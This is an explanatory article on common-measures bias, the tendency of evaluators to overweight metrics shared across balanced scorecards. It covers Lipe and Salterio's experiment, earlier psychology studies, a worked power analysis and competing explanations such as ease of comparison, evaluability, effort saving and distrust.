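# Common-measures bias: how evaluators weigh the metrics on a balanced scorecard

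## What are common and unique measures, and what is the bias?

Common-measures bias is the tendency, when judging several things on many metrics, to rely on the metrics they all share (common measures) and give too little weight to those that only one of them has (unique measures). Research on it comes from management accounting, where evaluators judge a company's divisions and the managers who run them. In 2000, *The Balanced Scorecard*, by Lipe and Salterio, reported an experiment in which evaluators used the measures that two divisions shared and disregarded the rest. The finding is disputed, because evaluators used both kinds of measure in a later study, *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, by Gagne, Hollister and Tully.

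The question matters to anyone who compares job candidates, suppliers or hospitals on a list of metrics, because the metrics for each are rarely all the same. The experiments concern business divisions, but people who assess AI systems are in a similar position when developers run some safety tests on every model and design others for only one.

### The balanced scorecard

A balanced scorecard is a report that a company uses to judge a business unit on perhaps twenty measures, grouped under four headings and chosen to fit the unit's strategy. Robert Kaplan, a professor at Harvard Business School, and David Norton, a consultant, introduced it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992. It grew out of a study Norton led in 1990, in which representatives of a dozen companies met every two months to develop a better way of measuring performance. Kaplan and Norton write in *The Balanced Scorecard*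 (1996) that the group worried that relying on summary financial figures was hurting companies' ability to create value in the future. They compare such a company's manager to a pilot who flies a jet with a single instrument.

Others had proposed non-financial measures before the balanced scorecard. In *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard*, Kaplan (2010) describes a staff group at General Electric in the 1950s that recommended one financial measure and seven non-financial ones for the company's units, including market share, product leadership and employee attitudes. GE never made the recommendation part of how it managed its units or rewarded their managers. Courts later convicted several of the units of price-fixing, and the managers blamed corporate pressure for short-term profits. According to Kaplan, most companies relied almost entirely on financial information and budgets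 until the 1990s.

Financial figures leave out a good deal because much of what makes a company valuable affects them late and indirectly. Kaplan describes a chain in which staff training improves service, better service raises customer satisfaction and then loyalty, and only then do revenue and margins grow. The value of a skill also depends on the company's strategy. Kaplan writes that a senior investment banker's knowledge and client relationships are immensely valuable to Goldman Sachs and nearly worthless to an online broker that competes on low cost.

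The scorecard keeps financial results as the final test and adds three more categories. The financial category covers how the company should look to its shareholders, and the customer category covers how it should look to its customers. The internal-process category covers the processes at which the company must excel. The learning-and-growth category covers the company's ability to keep changing and improving, which in practice means the skills, information and motivation of its staff.

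Advocates of the balanced scorecard want each unit to have its own scorecard. Kaplan and Norton treat a strategy as a set of guesses about cause and effect that managers can write as if-then statements. For example, if salespeople know the products better, they will sell more effectively, and if they sell more effectively, margins will rise. In their view, every measure on the scorecard should belong to such a chain, so units with different strategies need different measures. An outsider should be able to work out a unit's strategy from a good scorecard. They quote a division president who said he could have lived with losing his strategic plan on an aeroplane, but that a competitor who found his scorecard would be able to block his strategy.

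### Common and unique measures

A common measure appears on the scorecards of all the units being compared, while a unique measure appears on only one. *Mitigating Common Measures Bias* (Weiler, 2020), a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, uses the example of a fictional clothing retailer with two divisions. WorkWear sells business clothes to young professionals and is moving up-market, with more designer brands and a personal-shopper service. RadWear sells sportswear to young adults and is moving its sales online, where customers can order customised clothes.

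Return on sales appears on both divisions' scorecards and is therefore a common measure. The rating that customers give the personal-shopper programme appears only on WorkWear's, and is unique to it. Each scorecard has sixteen measures, four in each category, of which two are common and two unique:

| Category | On both scorecards | WorkWear only | RadWear only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Sales growth; return on sales | Return relative to retail space; new store sales | Revenue per online visit; share of sales made online |
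| Customer | Customer satisfaction; repeat sales | Personal-shopper programme rating; returns by customers | Website views without purchases; rating of online site |
| Internal process | Returns to suppliers; average markdowns | Major brand names per store; sales from new market leaders | Orders filled within a week; online orders filled with errors |
| Learning and growth | Suggestions per employee; training hours per employee | Customers per salesperson; tenure of sales staff | Employees with programming skills; stores with online kiosks |

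Whether a measure is common depends on which units are being compared. New store sales is unique to WorkWear here because RadWear does not report it. If the company instead compared WorkWear with a chain of shoe shops that also reported new store sales, the measure would be common.

### Leading and lagging measures

A lagging measure records the result of past decisions, and a leading measure tracks something that managers expect to produce results later. Kaplan and Norton observe that all scorecards share certain generic measures, such as profitability, market share and customer retention, and that these tend to lag. Leading measures tend to be unique to a unit because they track the specific steps by which it hopes to succeed.

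The difference between common and unique measures is especially wide in insurance. National Insurance, a pseudonym for a real property and casualty insurer, had had a decade of poor results when new managers took over. They began with measures that any rival would also have used, such as the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) and the frequency of claims. These were all lagging measures. Claims can take two to five years to arise and settle, so a change in how underwriters chose and priced risks would not affect claims frequency for at least a year, and would affect the loss ratio even later. The managers therefore wrote down their criteria for good underwriting and had auditors check a sample of each underwriter's policies against them. The share of new policies that passed became a leading measure, years ahead of the loss ratio, and it was tied to National's own idea of how to underwrite.

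Another of their disguised companies, Metro Bank, wanted branch staff to become financial advisers and sell a wider range of products. It could eventually judge the new approach by the average number of products sold per household, a lagging measure. The bank added a leading measure, the hours salespeople spent with customers, after a study found that they spent only a tenth of their time that way.

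Unique measures are often leading measures, but not always. Training hours per employee would ordinarily count as a leading measure, yet it appears on both of Weiler's scorecards. Return relative to retail space is unique to WorkWear but is a lagging measure. Kaplan and Norton acknowledge that leading measures of learning and growth were still rather generic in 1996, because few companies had tried to devise specific ones. Still, an evaluator who overlooks the unique measures will often miss the earliest evidence as well.

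### How to measure a weight

A measure's weight is how much an evaluator's rating changes when the measure changes. Researchers can ask evaluators how much each measure counted, which gives a stated weight, or infer the weight from the ratings, which gives a revealed weight. The two can differ. After a three-minute lesson on the scorecard, Weiler's participants said they gave more importance to several non-financial measures, but their ratings did not reflect this.

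A simple equation captures the revealed weights:

R = a + w_c C + w_u U

R is the rating that an evaluator gives a unit, on a scale from 0 (very poor) to 100 (excellent) in Weiler's case. C is the unit's average performance against target on the common measures, in per cent, and U is the same for the unique measures. The constant a is the rating of a unit that exactly meets its targets. The weights w_c and w_u are how many points the rating rises for each extra per cent against target on the common and unique measures, respectively. Performance must be signed so that a higher number is always better. For example, RadWear's target for website views without a purchase was 20%, so its actual figure of 19.6% counts as 2% better than target.

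To estimate the weights, an experimenter varies C and U separately. Weiler made two versions of the retailer's results and gave each participant one of them. RadWear beat every target by 2% in both. WorkWear beat its common targets by 8% and its unique targets by 2% in one version, and the reverse in the other. Each participant rated both divisions. The gap G is WorkWear's rating minus RadWear's, so the constant cancels. In the first version, WorkWear leads by six percentage points on the common measures only, so G = 6w_c. In the second, it leads by six points on the unique measures only, so G = 6w_u. As a hypothetical example, if the average gap were 12 points in the first version and 3 in the second, w_c would be 2 and w_u would be 0.5, and the same improvement would raise a division's rating four times as much on the common measures as on the unique ones.

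Participants may like one division more than the other, for instance because they prefer its strategy. If d is the size of this preference, the gaps become d + 6w_c and d + 6w_u. We can still find the difference between the weights by subtracting one gap from the other, but we can't work out either weight on its own. Weiler asked participants afterwards what they thought of the divisions' strategies and measures, and found no significant difference between the two divisions.

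A fuller design removes the problem. The experimenter writes four versions, in which the common measures favour either division and, independently, the unique measures favour either division, always by six points. Subtracting the average gap in the two versions where the common measures favour RadWear from the average gap in the two where they favour WorkWear gives 12w_c. The liking d cancels, and so do the unique measures, because they favour each division once in each pair. The same subtraction for the unique measures gives 12w_u. Lipe and Salterio crossed the two factors in this way. The resulting weights are averages over groups of people, so we can infer little from them about how any one participant reasoned.

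A larger weight on common measures (w_c) than on unique measures (w_u) is not enough to show bias. Beating a target by 8% on sales growth may be stronger evidence of good management than beating one by 8% on the number of brands per store. If so, a sensible evaluator would weight the two differently. "Bias" implies that common measures receive more weight, and unique measures less, than their information warrants, and the equation has no term for how much weight the information warrants.

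### Three patterns that are easy to confuse

An evaluator may favour common measures, favour financial measures, or neglect measures that are hard to interpret. These habits would lead to similar ratings on most real scorecards, and writers on the subject often don't distinguish between them. For example, Taylor (2004), summarising Lipe and Salterio's article, describes the concern as a focus on the "common measures", which she explains as the financial ones.

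Whether a measure is common or unique is separate from whether it is financial, but the two distinctions are easy to confuse. Weiler points out that financial measures are more likely than others to be common because they are numerical, companies calculate them by shared methods, and accountants have long added them up into company-wide statements, which also makes them familiar. The retailer's scorecards contain all four combinations. Sales growth is common and financial, and customer satisfaction is common and non-financial. New store sales is unique and financial, and orders filled within a week is unique and non-financial.

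With all four present, an experimenter can split each term of the equation in two:

R = a + w_cf C_f + w_cn C_n + w_uf U_f + w_un U_n

Here f marks the financial measures and n the non-financial ones. An evaluator who favours common measures because they are common will have w_cf above w_uf and w_cn above w_un. One who favours financial measures will have w_cf above w_cn and w_uf above w_un. If every common measure in an experiment were financial and every unique one non-financial, we could not distinguish these two preferences.

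Some measures are hard to interpret and others are easy on both sides of each distinction. RadWear had online kiosks in 76.5% of its stores against a target of 75%, and an evaluator may not know whether that is a major achievement or a trivial one. The measure "online orders filled with errors" is also unique to RadWear, but anyone can understand it. Some common measures, such as the number of suggestions per employee, are obscure too, but the evaluator can at least compare the two divisions' figures.

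Weiler's results hint that familiarity plays some part in the bias. When his student participants rated the importance of each measure, they put common measures above unique ones in the financial and customer categories, but unique above common in the other two. He suspects that the students recognised certain common measures from their accounting courses and relied on those. This evidence is weak because the students' stated weights had been a poor guide to how they rated the divisions. A more direct test would be to tell evaluators what each unique measure means and why the division tracks it, without changing the figures. If the revealed weight on unique measures then rose to match the weight on common ones, unfamiliarity had been keeping it low. If evaluators understood the unique measures and still gave them less weight, that would suggest the bias comes from commonness itself.

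## What did the first experiments find?

Psychologists reported that people favour shared information long before the balanced scorecard existed. In *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974) asked people to compare pairs of students on the grade point average (GPA) each was likely to earn at college. Each student had one score on a dimension common to both, such as English skills, and one on a dimension unique to that student, such as quantitative aptitude for one and "need to achieve success" for the other. Judges could compare the two English scores directly, but had no equally direct way to weigh one student's quantitative aptitude against the other's need to achieve success. They gave the common dimension more weight than the unique ones.

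### How the weights decide a comparison

This can change which of two students a judge expects to do better. Suppose the average score on every dimension is 500. Student A has 560 for English and 520 for quantitative aptitude, while student B has 500 for English and 600 for need to achieve. A judge who counts every point above average equally gives A 80 (60 for English and 20 for aptitude) and B 100, and so expects B to do better. If the judge counts English double, A gets 140 and B still gets 100, so the judge expects A to do better.

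An experimenter can work backwards from many such judgements to the weights behind them. Let J be how much better a judge expects A to do than B, and let E, Q and N be the scores for English, quantitative aptitude and need to achieve:

J = k + b_E (E_A − E_B) + b_Q Q_A − b_N N_B

Here k is a constant. Regression, a statistical method for fitting an equation to data, finds the weights b_E, b_Q and b_N that best reproduce the judge's answers over a long series of pairs. These weights are revealed weights, like w_c and w_u in the scorecard equation.

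If b_E is larger than b_Q, the reason may simply be that English matters more for college grades. An experimenter can address this by making English common in some pairs and unique in others. English predicts grades equally well in either role, so its predictive value alone can't explain a difference in weight between the two. Slovic and MacPhillamy made this kind of comparison and found that a dimension counted for more when it was common than when it was unique.

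A fair comparison uses the weight a judge gives each point, because how much of the variation in the judgements a dimension explains also depends on how much its scores vary. The difference between two English scores varies more from pair to pair than a single English score does, by a factor of about 1.4 if the two scores are independent. English would therefore explain more of the variation in the judgements when it was common, even if the judge valued every point the same whether English was common or unique.

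### Attempts to remove the effect

Slovic and MacPhillamy ran five experiments, varying the conditions to see whether the effect would go away. In one variation, they cautioned judges not to give the common dimension extra weight. This did not reduce the effect, which suggests the judges were not following a policy they could easily drop. They may not have known how much weight they were giving that dimension.

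The experimenters also tried scores with equal means and standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). Scores on different scales are hard to compare. If quantitative aptitude runs from 200 to 800 and need to achieve runs from 0 to 50, a judge has to work out whether 650 on one is better than 41 on the other. With equal means and standard deviations, 600 is equally far above average on every dimension, and the judge needs no conversion. The effect was just as strong, so differences in scale were not the cause, or at least not the main one.

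The most demanding variation gave people the correct answers and rewarded them for accuracy. If the correct answers gave the common dimension no special weight, a judge who overweighted it would have seen repeated errors in the same direction and lost some of the reward. The effect persisted here too. Slovic and MacPhillamy's explanation was that it is mentally easier to compare two things on the same dimension than across dimensions, an idea that later researchers developed further.

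This setting differs from a scorecard in ways that could matter. An experimenter can tell a judge that a prediction was wrong by checking the student's actual GPA, but there is no equivalent figure for a division manager's performance. The judges also had only three dimensions to consider, and nobody had chosen the unique ones to suit the particular student. A company picks a division's unique measures to fit its strategy, so an evaluator who knows the strategy has a reason to pay attention to them.

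### Lipe and Salterio's case

Marlys Lipe, of the University of Oklahoma, and Steven Salterio, of the University of Waterloo, brought the question into accounting. They asked how mixing common and unique measures affects the way superiors evaluate a business unit. As Taylor notes in her summary, they expected the bias to appear even when evaluators judged each division on its own. This was a bold prediction because a scorecard gives a target for every measure, so an evaluator can judge a division's customer referrals against the target without looking at any other division. Slovic and MacPhillamy's judges, by contrast, had to compare two students, so the task almost guaranteed a preference for the measures the students shared.

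Their participants were 58 MBA students who took the role of a senior executive at a firm specialising in women's clothing. The case follows the example of Kenyon Stores, a retailer in Kaplan and Norton's 1996 book. The students read about the strategies of two divisions, RadWear and WorkWear, and received a scorecard for each with targets and actual results. They then rated each division manager's performance on a scale from 0 to 100.

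Weiler later reused the sixteen-measure layout of these scorecards and their eight common measures. The unique measures in Lipe and Salterio's case were as follows:

| Category | RadWear only | WorkWear only |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | New store sales; sales per square foot | Sales per visit; catalogue sales |
| Customer | Mystery-shopper rating; returns by customers | Growth in customers who buy from no other supplier; referrals per month |
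| Internal process | Major brand names per store; sales from new merchandise lines | Orders filled within a week; catalogue orders filled with errors |
| Learning and growth | Average tenure of sales staff; stores computerised | Sales managers with MBAs; staff with database certification |

RadWear's measures suit a chain of shops, and WorkWear's suit a business that sells through visits and a catalogue. Weiler's retailer has divisions with the same names, but there WorkWear has most of the shop measures and RadWear sells online. Lipe and Salterio put considerable effort into developing and checking their measures, which is one reason Gagne and colleagues reused them.

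Every category contains both common and unique measures, so if only the common measures affected evaluations, it would be hard to explain the effect by a preference for financial measures.

### Four versions of the results

Lipe and Salterio varied the results and kept the measures the same. Every result beat its target, but by different amounts. When a set of measures favoured a division, that division beat its targets on them by about 10.6% on average, while the other division beat its own by about 6.5%. The difference is modest. If WorkWear's target had been 60 referrals a month, for example, 6.5% above target would be about 64 and 10.6% above would be about 66.

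Crossing the two factors gave four versions. Each participant saw only one, so fourteen or fifteen people saw each version. If participants had seen all four, they might have noticed what was changing and guessed the experiment's purpose.

The most informative versions are those in which the common and unique measures favour different divisions. If the common measures favour WorkWear and the unique ones favour RadWear, the divisions are level on average across their sixteen measures, so an evaluator who weights every measure equally should rate the two managers about the same. One who looks only at the common measures should rate WorkWear's manager higher, by as much as if WorkWear had led on every measure.

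The table below shows this for two imaginary evaluators. The first adds one point to a division's rating for each per cent above target, on common and unique measures alike. The second adds two points for each per cent on the common measures and none for the unique ones. The gap is WorkWear's rating minus RadWear's, leaving out any preference for one division over the other.

| Common measures favour | Unique measures favour | WorkWear's lead on all measures | Gap if both kinds count equally | Gap if only common measures count |
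|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkWear | WorkWear | 4.1% | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| WorkWear | RadWear | 0 | 0 | 8.2 |
| RadWear | WorkWear | 0 | 0 | −8.2 |
| RadWear | RadWear | −4.1% | −8.2 | −8.2 |

The two evaluators give identical ratings in the top and bottom rows, where one division is better on every measure. An experiment with only those versions could not distinguish between the evaluators.

The participants behaved more like the second evaluator. They rated a manager more highly when the common measures favoured that manager's division. Lipe and Salterio found no similar effect for the unique measures, which made up half of each scorecard and included nearly everything that distinguished RadWear's scorecard from WorkWear's. They concluded that only the common measures affected the evaluations.

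The procedure makes this more surprising. Gagne and colleagues, who followed the published procedure as closely as they could, had each participant rate one manager before turning to the other division's scorecard. If Lipe and Salterio's participants worked in the same order, they gave the first rating before seeing the other division's figures, unless they read ahead or went back to change it. At that point, return on sales was no easier to compare than sales per square foot, because each had only its own target beside it. Ease of comparison can therefore explain the second rating more readily than the first.

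### Why the weight on unique measures may not be zero

Failing to find an effect does not show that the effect is zero. Lipe and Salterio tested whether the difference between two groups of participants was larger than chance would often produce. If it was not, either there was no difference or the experiment was too small to detect it. With 58 people and a gap of 4.1 percentage points between good and less good results, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate weight.

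The estimate of w_u rests on the difference between the average gaps of two groups of about 29 participants each. That difference should be 8.2w_u, because the lead on the unique measures is 4.1 points in opposite directions for the two groups. If the gap has a standard deviation of 12 points across participants, a figure chosen only for illustration, the standard error is 12 × √(2/29), or about 3.2 points. The standard error measures how far chance tends to push an estimate from the truth. By the usual convention, the difference would then have to be about 6.3 points to be statistically significant.

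If the true w_u were 0.5, the expected difference would be 4.1 points, which the experiment would detect about one time in four. If the true w_c were 1, the expected difference for the common measures would be 8.2 points, which it would detect nearly three times in four. So if unique measures counted half as much as common ones, slightly more than half of such experiments would find a significant effect for the common measures but not for the unique ones. A reader who took a nonsignificant result to mean no effect would conclude that evaluators had ignored the unique measures.

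Even if both kinds of measure had a weight of 1, the experiment would detect the effect of the common measures and miss that of the unique ones about one time in five. The opposite would happen just as often, so one experiment that detects only the common effect is some evidence of bias but well short of proof. All these figures depend on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 6 points instead of 12, the experiment would detect a weight of 0.5 nearly three times in four, and a null result would be much more informative.

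A significant effect for one kind of measure and a non-significant effect for the other does not establish that the two effects differ significantly. A better test of bias compares the two weights directly, using only the two versions in which the common and unique measures point in opposite directions. The difference between the average gaps in those versions is 8.2(w_c − w_u). This comparison uses only half the participants, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 4.5 points in the example.

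The small differences in the results may also have mattered psychologically. Gagne and colleagues suggest that participants were unwilling or unable to interpret such small variations in unfamiliar measures, especially when every figure was above target. They got a different result when they made the variations much larger. On this view, Lipe and Salterio measured the weight that evaluators give to unique measures when the differences are slight and every result is above target. An evaluator who sees 64 referrals against a target of 60 may reasonably be satisfied and move on, but might react quite differently to 48.

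The claim that only the common measures affected the evaluations accurately describes which effects the test detected, but it is too strong as an estimate of w_u.

### What Lipe and Salterio thought would follow

Lipe and Salterio argued that if superiors disregard unique measures when they evaluate past performance, people are also more likely to disregard those measures when they make decisions about the future. They also argued that evaluators may be neglecting leading measures, which are more often unique, in favor of lagging ones. The problem could affect many companies, since Gagne and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, had adopted the balanced scorecard by the end of 2000.

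Suppose RadWear's manager has money for either more staff training, which raises a common measure, or better service in the shops, which raises the mystery-shopper rating. If head office rates managers on the common measures alone, the manager has a personal reason to choose the training, even if better service would do more for RadWear's strategy. The manager would learn to ignore the shopper rating, even though head office chose it to fit the division.

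This is an inference from the ratings, since none of the 58 students made decisions about a division's future. Managers also have reasons besides their ratings to care about unique measures. If WorkWear is slow to fill orders, customers will eventually leave, and repeat sales, a common measure, will fall. A manager who expects to still be there when that happens should watch order times anyway. The worry is greatest where the consequences arrive late and managers change jobs often, because a manager can then do well on the common measures and leave before the effects of neglecting the unique ones appear.

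The argument about timing is strongest for businesses like National Insurance, where the measures shared with rivals were all lagging. Lipe and Salterio's scorecards are a poor test of it because, like Weiler's, they have both leading and lagging measures among the common and the unique ones. Participants who ignored every unique measure would have missed some early warnings, such as late orders at WorkWear, but they would still have had the training figures for both divisions.

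## Why do evaluators favour measures they can compare?

Slovic and MacPhillamy proposed that people favour common measures because they are easier to compare. This explanation fits a task in which people must say which of two students will do better, but it fits Lipe and Salterio's study less well because the evaluators rated each manager separately.

Researchers have proposed other causes. Evaluators may be unable to tell whether a figure is good or bad when they have nothing to compare it to, they may skip measures to save effort, or they may doubt figures that only one division reports. Any of these would lead them to give unique measures less weight, but each needs a different remedy.

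### Ease of comparison

Psychologists who study similarity distinguish alignable differences from nonalignable ones. Lindemann and Markman (1996), in *Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice*, use a dog and a cat as an example. The dog barks and the cat meows, which is an alignable difference because both animals make a noise. The dog also fetches and the cat doesn't, which is a nonalignable difference because the cat does nothing that corresponds to fetching. A difference between two divisions' results on a common measure is alignable, while a unique measure is a nonalignable difference because it has no counterpart on the other division's scorecard.

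Markman and Medin reported in 1995 that people choosing between video games mostly justified their choices by alignable differences. Lindemann and Markman tested whether this would hold when the nonalignable differences were important. They wrote 16 pairs of statements about colleges, on topics from academic reputation to the quality of the gym, and had one group rate how much each topic mattered. A separate group of 56 people read descriptions of two colleges at a time and chose one for a younger sibling. Each pair of descriptions contained two alignable and two nonalignable differences. Every statement was part of an alignable difference in some versions and a nonalignable one in others, so its content could not explain the result.

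Over four choices, the 32 people who typed their reasons mentioned an average of 2.94 alignable facts and 1.81 nonalignable ones. The 24 who thought aloud mentioned 5.96 and 3.66, respectively. On the important topics, people thinking aloud mentioned alignable facts twice as often as nonalignable ones (3.17 against 1.58). Importance had little effect, although Lindemann and Markman admit that their important and unimportant topics may not have differed enough.

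One participant compared two colleges on the accessibility of their teachers and the number of programmes they offered, and called them "really similar". The participant never mentioned that one college put great emphasis on teaching and the other had an excellent academic reputation, though Columbia students considered both among the most important facts about a college.

These figures show only what people mentioned, and a fact may be easier to put into words than to act on. Slovic and MacPhillamy's regressions are better evidence about weight because they are based on the judgements themselves. Psychologists also disagree about how much alignable differences stand out. Estes and Hasson (2004) challenged the claim that they do, and Jameson (2005) defended it with new data.

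People may ignore a small difference even on a dimension that two options share. *Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky with five bets, A to E. Bet A offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later bet offered 25 cents less and one more chance in 24, so E offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. People chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring bets, but they chose E over A. One interpretation is that they ignored a difference of one chance in 24 but took a difference of four into account. If evaluators treat scorecards in this way, a common measure on which two divisions are nearly level may have very little effect on their judgement.

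### Judging a figure on its own

The evaluability hypothesis concerns how hard it is to judge a single number. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) describe a study in which participants imagined owning a consulting firm and needing a programmer who could write in a language called KY. Some saw two candidates side by side, others saw only one, and all said what salary they would pay.

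| | KY programs written | Grade point average (out of 5) | Salary when people saw both | Salary when people saw one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced candidate | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Candidate with high grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The participants knew what a 4.9 meant because their own university used the five-point scale, but few could have said whether ten KY programs was a lot. Those who saw only one candidate therefore gave the number of programs little weight and based the salary on grades. Those who saw both candidates side by side could tell that 70 programs was far more than 10, and they offered the more experienced candidate a higher salary.

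How well people can judge a lone number depends on what else they know about it. Hsee and colleagues illustrate this with two applicants to a business school who score 610 and 590 on the admissions test:

- People who know only that higher is better will rate the two applicants about the same.
- People who also know the average will rate a score as good or bad according to which side of the average it falls. An average of 500 makes both applicants good, while an average of 600 makes one good and the other bad.
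- People who know the best and worst possible scores can place each applicant between them. The gap of 20 points will then look larger on a range of 550 to 650 than on a range of 400 to 800.

Lindemann and Markman found something similar with their college statements. Each topic had a positive and a neutral version, and 60 people rated how positive the statements were. For the 12 topics whose positive version people rated as more positive, the two versions were 2.22 points apart on a seven-point scale when people saw them together, but only 1.11 points apart when different people saw each one alone. Lindemann and Markman chose these topics after seeing the data, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people find it hard to say how good an isolated fact is.

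On a scorecard without targets, evaluability would produce a common-measures bias whenever the evaluator could see both divisions, because the other division's results provide a reference point only for common measures. An evaluator who saw a single scorecard would lack that reference point, so common measures would keep an advantage only if they were already familiar.

Most real evaluations fall between joint and separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues point out that a person who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare them. An evaluator who rates RadWear's manager first still has that manager in mind when rating WorkWear's.

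### Why targets help with one problem and not the other

A target gives evaluators a reference point, so it should make unique measures easier to judge. WorkWear's 64 referrals a month are hard to judge alone, but they are clearly good against a target of 60.

Knowing the target helps less than it seems to when every result is above it, as in Lipe and Salterio's experiment. People who know only this neutral point will rate a narrow success and a wider one much the same, because both count as good. On the common measures, evaluators could also compare the result with the other division's figure. Hsee and colleagues add that people guess at the scale, and assume that a score far above average is better than one just above it. Evaluators should therefore notice large gaps even when all the results are on the same side of the target, which fits Gagne and colleagues' suggestion that the gaps in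 the original experiment were too small for participants to interpret.

Even perfectly evaluable unique measures remain hard to compare with one another. Suppose WorkWear beats its referrals target by 10% and RadWear beats its mystery-shopper target by 6%. Let v_R be what one per cent on referrals is worth to the company and v_M what one per cent on the shopper rating is worth. WorkWear's advantage on these two measures is:

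10v_R − 6v_M

This is positive only if v_R is more than 0.6 times v_M. The evaluator therefore has to judge how much referrals are worth relative to shopper ratings, and can't get this from the targets. Suppose instead that both divisions report training hours, and WorkWear beats its target by 10% and RadWear by 6%. WorkWear's advantage is 4v_T, where v_T is the worth of beating the training target by one per cent. This is positive as long as training is worth something, so the evaluator can tell that WorkWear is ahead on training before deciding how much the lead matters.

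Slovic and MacPhillamy's study comes close to testing whether people favour common measures because the other measures are hard to evaluate. It used scores with equal means and standard deviations, which do much of what a target does. The equal scales did not weaken the effect, so poor evaluability can't be the whole cause, at least when people judge two things together.

A scorecard experiment could separate the two explanations more clearly by giving the divisions different targets on a common measure. Suppose WorkWear provides 33 training hours against a target of 36, and RadWear provides 30 against a target of 27. WorkWear is three hours ahead, but it has missed its target by 8% while RadWear has beaten its own by 11%. Evaluators should favour WorkWear on this measure if they compare the divisions directly, and RadWear if they rely on targets.

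### Saving effort

An evaluator comparing two scorecards, each with a target and a result for sixteen measures, sees 64 numbers. Kasingku and Goedono (2017) treat Lipe and Salterio's finding as a case of information overload, in which a scorecard contains more information than a person can process. In *Interpreting the balanced scorecard*, Rich (2007) found that experienced managers did not weight all the measures equally and often began with simplifying strategies.

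The idea that people simplify choices to save effort is older than the scorecard. John Payne reported in 1976 that people choosing between two apartments weighed one feature against another, but that people with six or twelve to choose from quickly discarded some based on very little information. Payne, Bettman and Johnson later developed this into a theory, set out in their 1993 book *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, that people weigh the accuracy of a decision method against the effort it takes.

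Effort saving can't explain the bias alone, because a tired evaluator could also save effort by ignoring everything in the learning-and-growth category. To explain why evaluators favour common measures, we have to add that these take less effort to use, which is the ease-of-comparison explanation again. But effort saving does add a prediction about motivation and load. If evaluators neglect unique measures to save work, they should neglect them less when the scorecard is short, when they have plenty of time or when they are rewarded for accuracy.

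The little evidence available is against the idea that evaluators favour common measures to save effort. Slovic and MacPhillamy's judges had only two scores for each student and a reward for accuracy, and they still overweighted the common dimension. In *Information integration in multiple-cue judgments*, Slovic and Brehmer tested whether people save effort in another way, by treating a curved relationship as a straight line when they have to combine several cues. Three experiments gave no support for this. We can't infer much from either result about someone with 64 numbers to read. A heavy load may well strengthen the bias, even though the bias also occurs without it.

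### Distrust of the measure

An evaluator may fully understand a unique measure and still discount it because it is harder to verify. Head office can often check one division's return on sales against another's, and accountants calculate the figure by a standard method. When only one division reports how many of its orders it filled within a week, head office has less evidence that the figure is accurate, particularly if the division's own staff collect it and their manager's rating depends on it.

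Doubting a measure differs from being unfamiliar with it, which Weiler suspected of his students. Someone who doesn't know what a measure means needs an explanation, while someone who doesn't believe it needs evidence that it is accurate. Assurance, in which an independent party vouches for the quality of the measures, addresses disbelief. *The Balanced Scorecard as a strategy evaluation tool* (Panggabean, 2015) notes that Libby, Salterio and Webb tested two remedies in 2004, assurance and accountability. If assurance leads evaluators to give unique measures more weight, doubt was probably keeping that weight low.

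The bias can occur without distrust. The students being judged in Slovic and MacPhillamy's study had no part in choosing their tests, yet participants gave the same dimension more weight when both students had a score on it than when only one did. People also don't automatically suspect a claim they can't compare with another. Lindemann and Markman's raters gave statements an average of 5.49 out of 7 when they saw them alone and 4.95 when they saw them in pairs. But nobody's pay depended on those statements, and evaluators could reasonably be more wary of a manager's figures.

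### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what would reduce the bias. The table sets out what should follow if each were the only cause.

| Cause | Having to justify the rating | Assurance | Training | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of comparison | Little change, or more bias | No change | Little change unless it teaches how much the measures are worth relative to one another | Less bias when evaluators see one scorecard at a time |
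| Poor evaluability | Little change | No change | Less bias once evaluators know what a normal result is | Less bias when each figure comes with a target and a typical range |
| Effort saving | Less bias | No change | Less bias if practice makes the scorecard quicker to read | Less bias with fewer measures or a ready-made summary |
| Distrust | Little change, or more bias | Less bias | Little change unless it covers how the division collects its data | No change |

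Assurance gives the cleanest test, because it should reduce the bias only if distrust is a cause. Training is harder to interpret, since a good course would teach people what the measures mean, what results to expect and how to read a scorecard quickly, all at once.

Lindemann and Markman give a reason to think that knowledge matters, citing a 1992 study by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr in which bicycle experts were more likely than less knowledgeable people to take account of missing information. An expert who knows what a good frame weighs can judge a bicycle without comparing it to another. Similarly, someone who has run a catalogue business might know at once whether errors in 2% of orders are acceptable. This favours evaluability over effort saving as the explanation, although an expert probably also reads faster.

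Making evaluators justify their ratings could weaken or strengthen their preference for common measures. If they favour common measures to save effort, accountability should make them read more carefully. But people may also turn to whatever is easiest to defend. In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, Slovic had people choose between options they valued equally, and took the results as support for the view that people choose in ways they can easily explain and justify. "WorkWear had the higher return on sales" is easier to defend to a boss than "I judged WorkWear's referrals to be worth more than RadWear's shopper ratings". According to Panggabean, Libby and colleagues found that accountability led evaluators to put more weight on unique measures, which fits effort saving better than a search for easy justifications.

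The kind of judgement may matter as well. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability, or having to justify how one reached a judgement, helps people who work out what each cue contributes. It helps only when the cues' effects add up, not when they depend on one another. Averaging sixteen results against target is a simple sum. A scorecard designed as Kaplan and Norton recommend is less simple, because faster delivery may be worth little until the sales staff know the products.

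### What eye-tracking can add

Ratings show how much weight an evaluator gave a measure, but not how the evaluator arrived at that weight. An evaluator who never read a unique measure will produce the same ratings as one who read it and dismissed it. Researchers can use eye-trackers, which record where a person looks and for how long, to tell these two evaluators apart.

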